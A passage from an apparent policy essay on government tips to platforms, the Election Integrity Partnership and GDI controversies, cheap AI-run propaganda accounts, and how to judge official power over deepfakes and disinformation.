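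In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents that she said showed the centre was heavily involved in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which DiResta helped to run. DiResta writes that the centre sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and that none contained a request to remove anything. She says the partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent.

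The critics have better evidence than the fifteen tips, which are few for a censorship scheme. In 2021 the centre funded GDI, the group that now proposes a list of websites for chatbots to ignore. GDI later published a list of the ten American news sites it considered most likely to spread disinformation, nearly all of them conservative or libertarian, and it encouraged advertisers to avoid risky sites. The State Department said its money had paid for work abroad. Even so, an American editor could reasonably object to a government office supporting an organisation that tried to cut off the editor's income.

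An official's tip about a post can also put pressure on a platform without containing a threat, particularly if the government is deciding whether to sue the company. People whose posts disappear have no way to learn that an official was involved. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs couldn't show that those contacts had caused the removals. If officials had to publish each tip within a few weeks, along with what the platform did, a plaintiff could show that connection, and officials would have reason to be careful.

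The closures had drawbacks as well. When X announced that it had found the suspected Chinese bot farm, Rogers praised the announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that her old team and Twitter used to do that. Back then, outsiders could check the company's findings, but now the public mostly has to trust X. Musk's companies also build data centres of the kind that some of the accounts were criticising, so a voter who opposes a data centre can't tell whether the Chinese campaign is real or a claim that suits Musk's interests.

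Both sides of this dispute say they want to expose propaganda instead of removing it. They disagree about whether officials can help expose it without pressuring platforms to remove it. Intelligence agencies sometimes know who runs a network when nobody else could find out, and that information is lost if officials are shut out altogether. But letting them pass it to companies in private creates the danger that Rogers describes, whichever party is in office.

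### More necessary and more dangerous

Cheap persuasion strengthens the case for some government powers. When a swarm of AI-run accounts costs a few dollars a day, more people will run one, and someone with legal authority may have to find out who is behind it. Ordinary readers can't trace payments, inspect login records, or see what instructions a company gave its chatbot.

AI also makes official power over content more dangerous, because a government can now flood readers with propaganda and censor its critics at the same time. In the earlier example, flooding left a reader with one critical post every ten days instead of one a day. If the government can also remove half of the critical posts as false, she sees one every twenty days. Neither step silences the critics completely, and officials could defend each removal individually.

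AI seems to have most increased the need for government powers to uncover disguise and the danger of powers to judge truth. Powers to uncover disguise can be dangerous too, since a government can use a disclosure law to find its critics. A rule is easier to trust if it covers the government's own messages, if a court has to approve any order, and if the people who wrote it would accept their opponents enforcing it. Bailey, for instance, went from suing over federal pressure on platforms to threatening an AI company over its chatbot's answers.

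American states could provide better evidence on how officials use these powers. Researchers could collect every complaint, threat and prosecution under the 29 deepfake laws, including letters that never led to a case, since a threat can be enough to make somebody delete a video. For each one, they could record the party of the official, the accused and the candidate in the video. They would have to adjust for any difference in how many deepfakes each party's supporters make. If officials of both parties mostly pursued fakes that hurt their own side and ignored equally false ones that helped it, that would strongly support Schauer's distrust.
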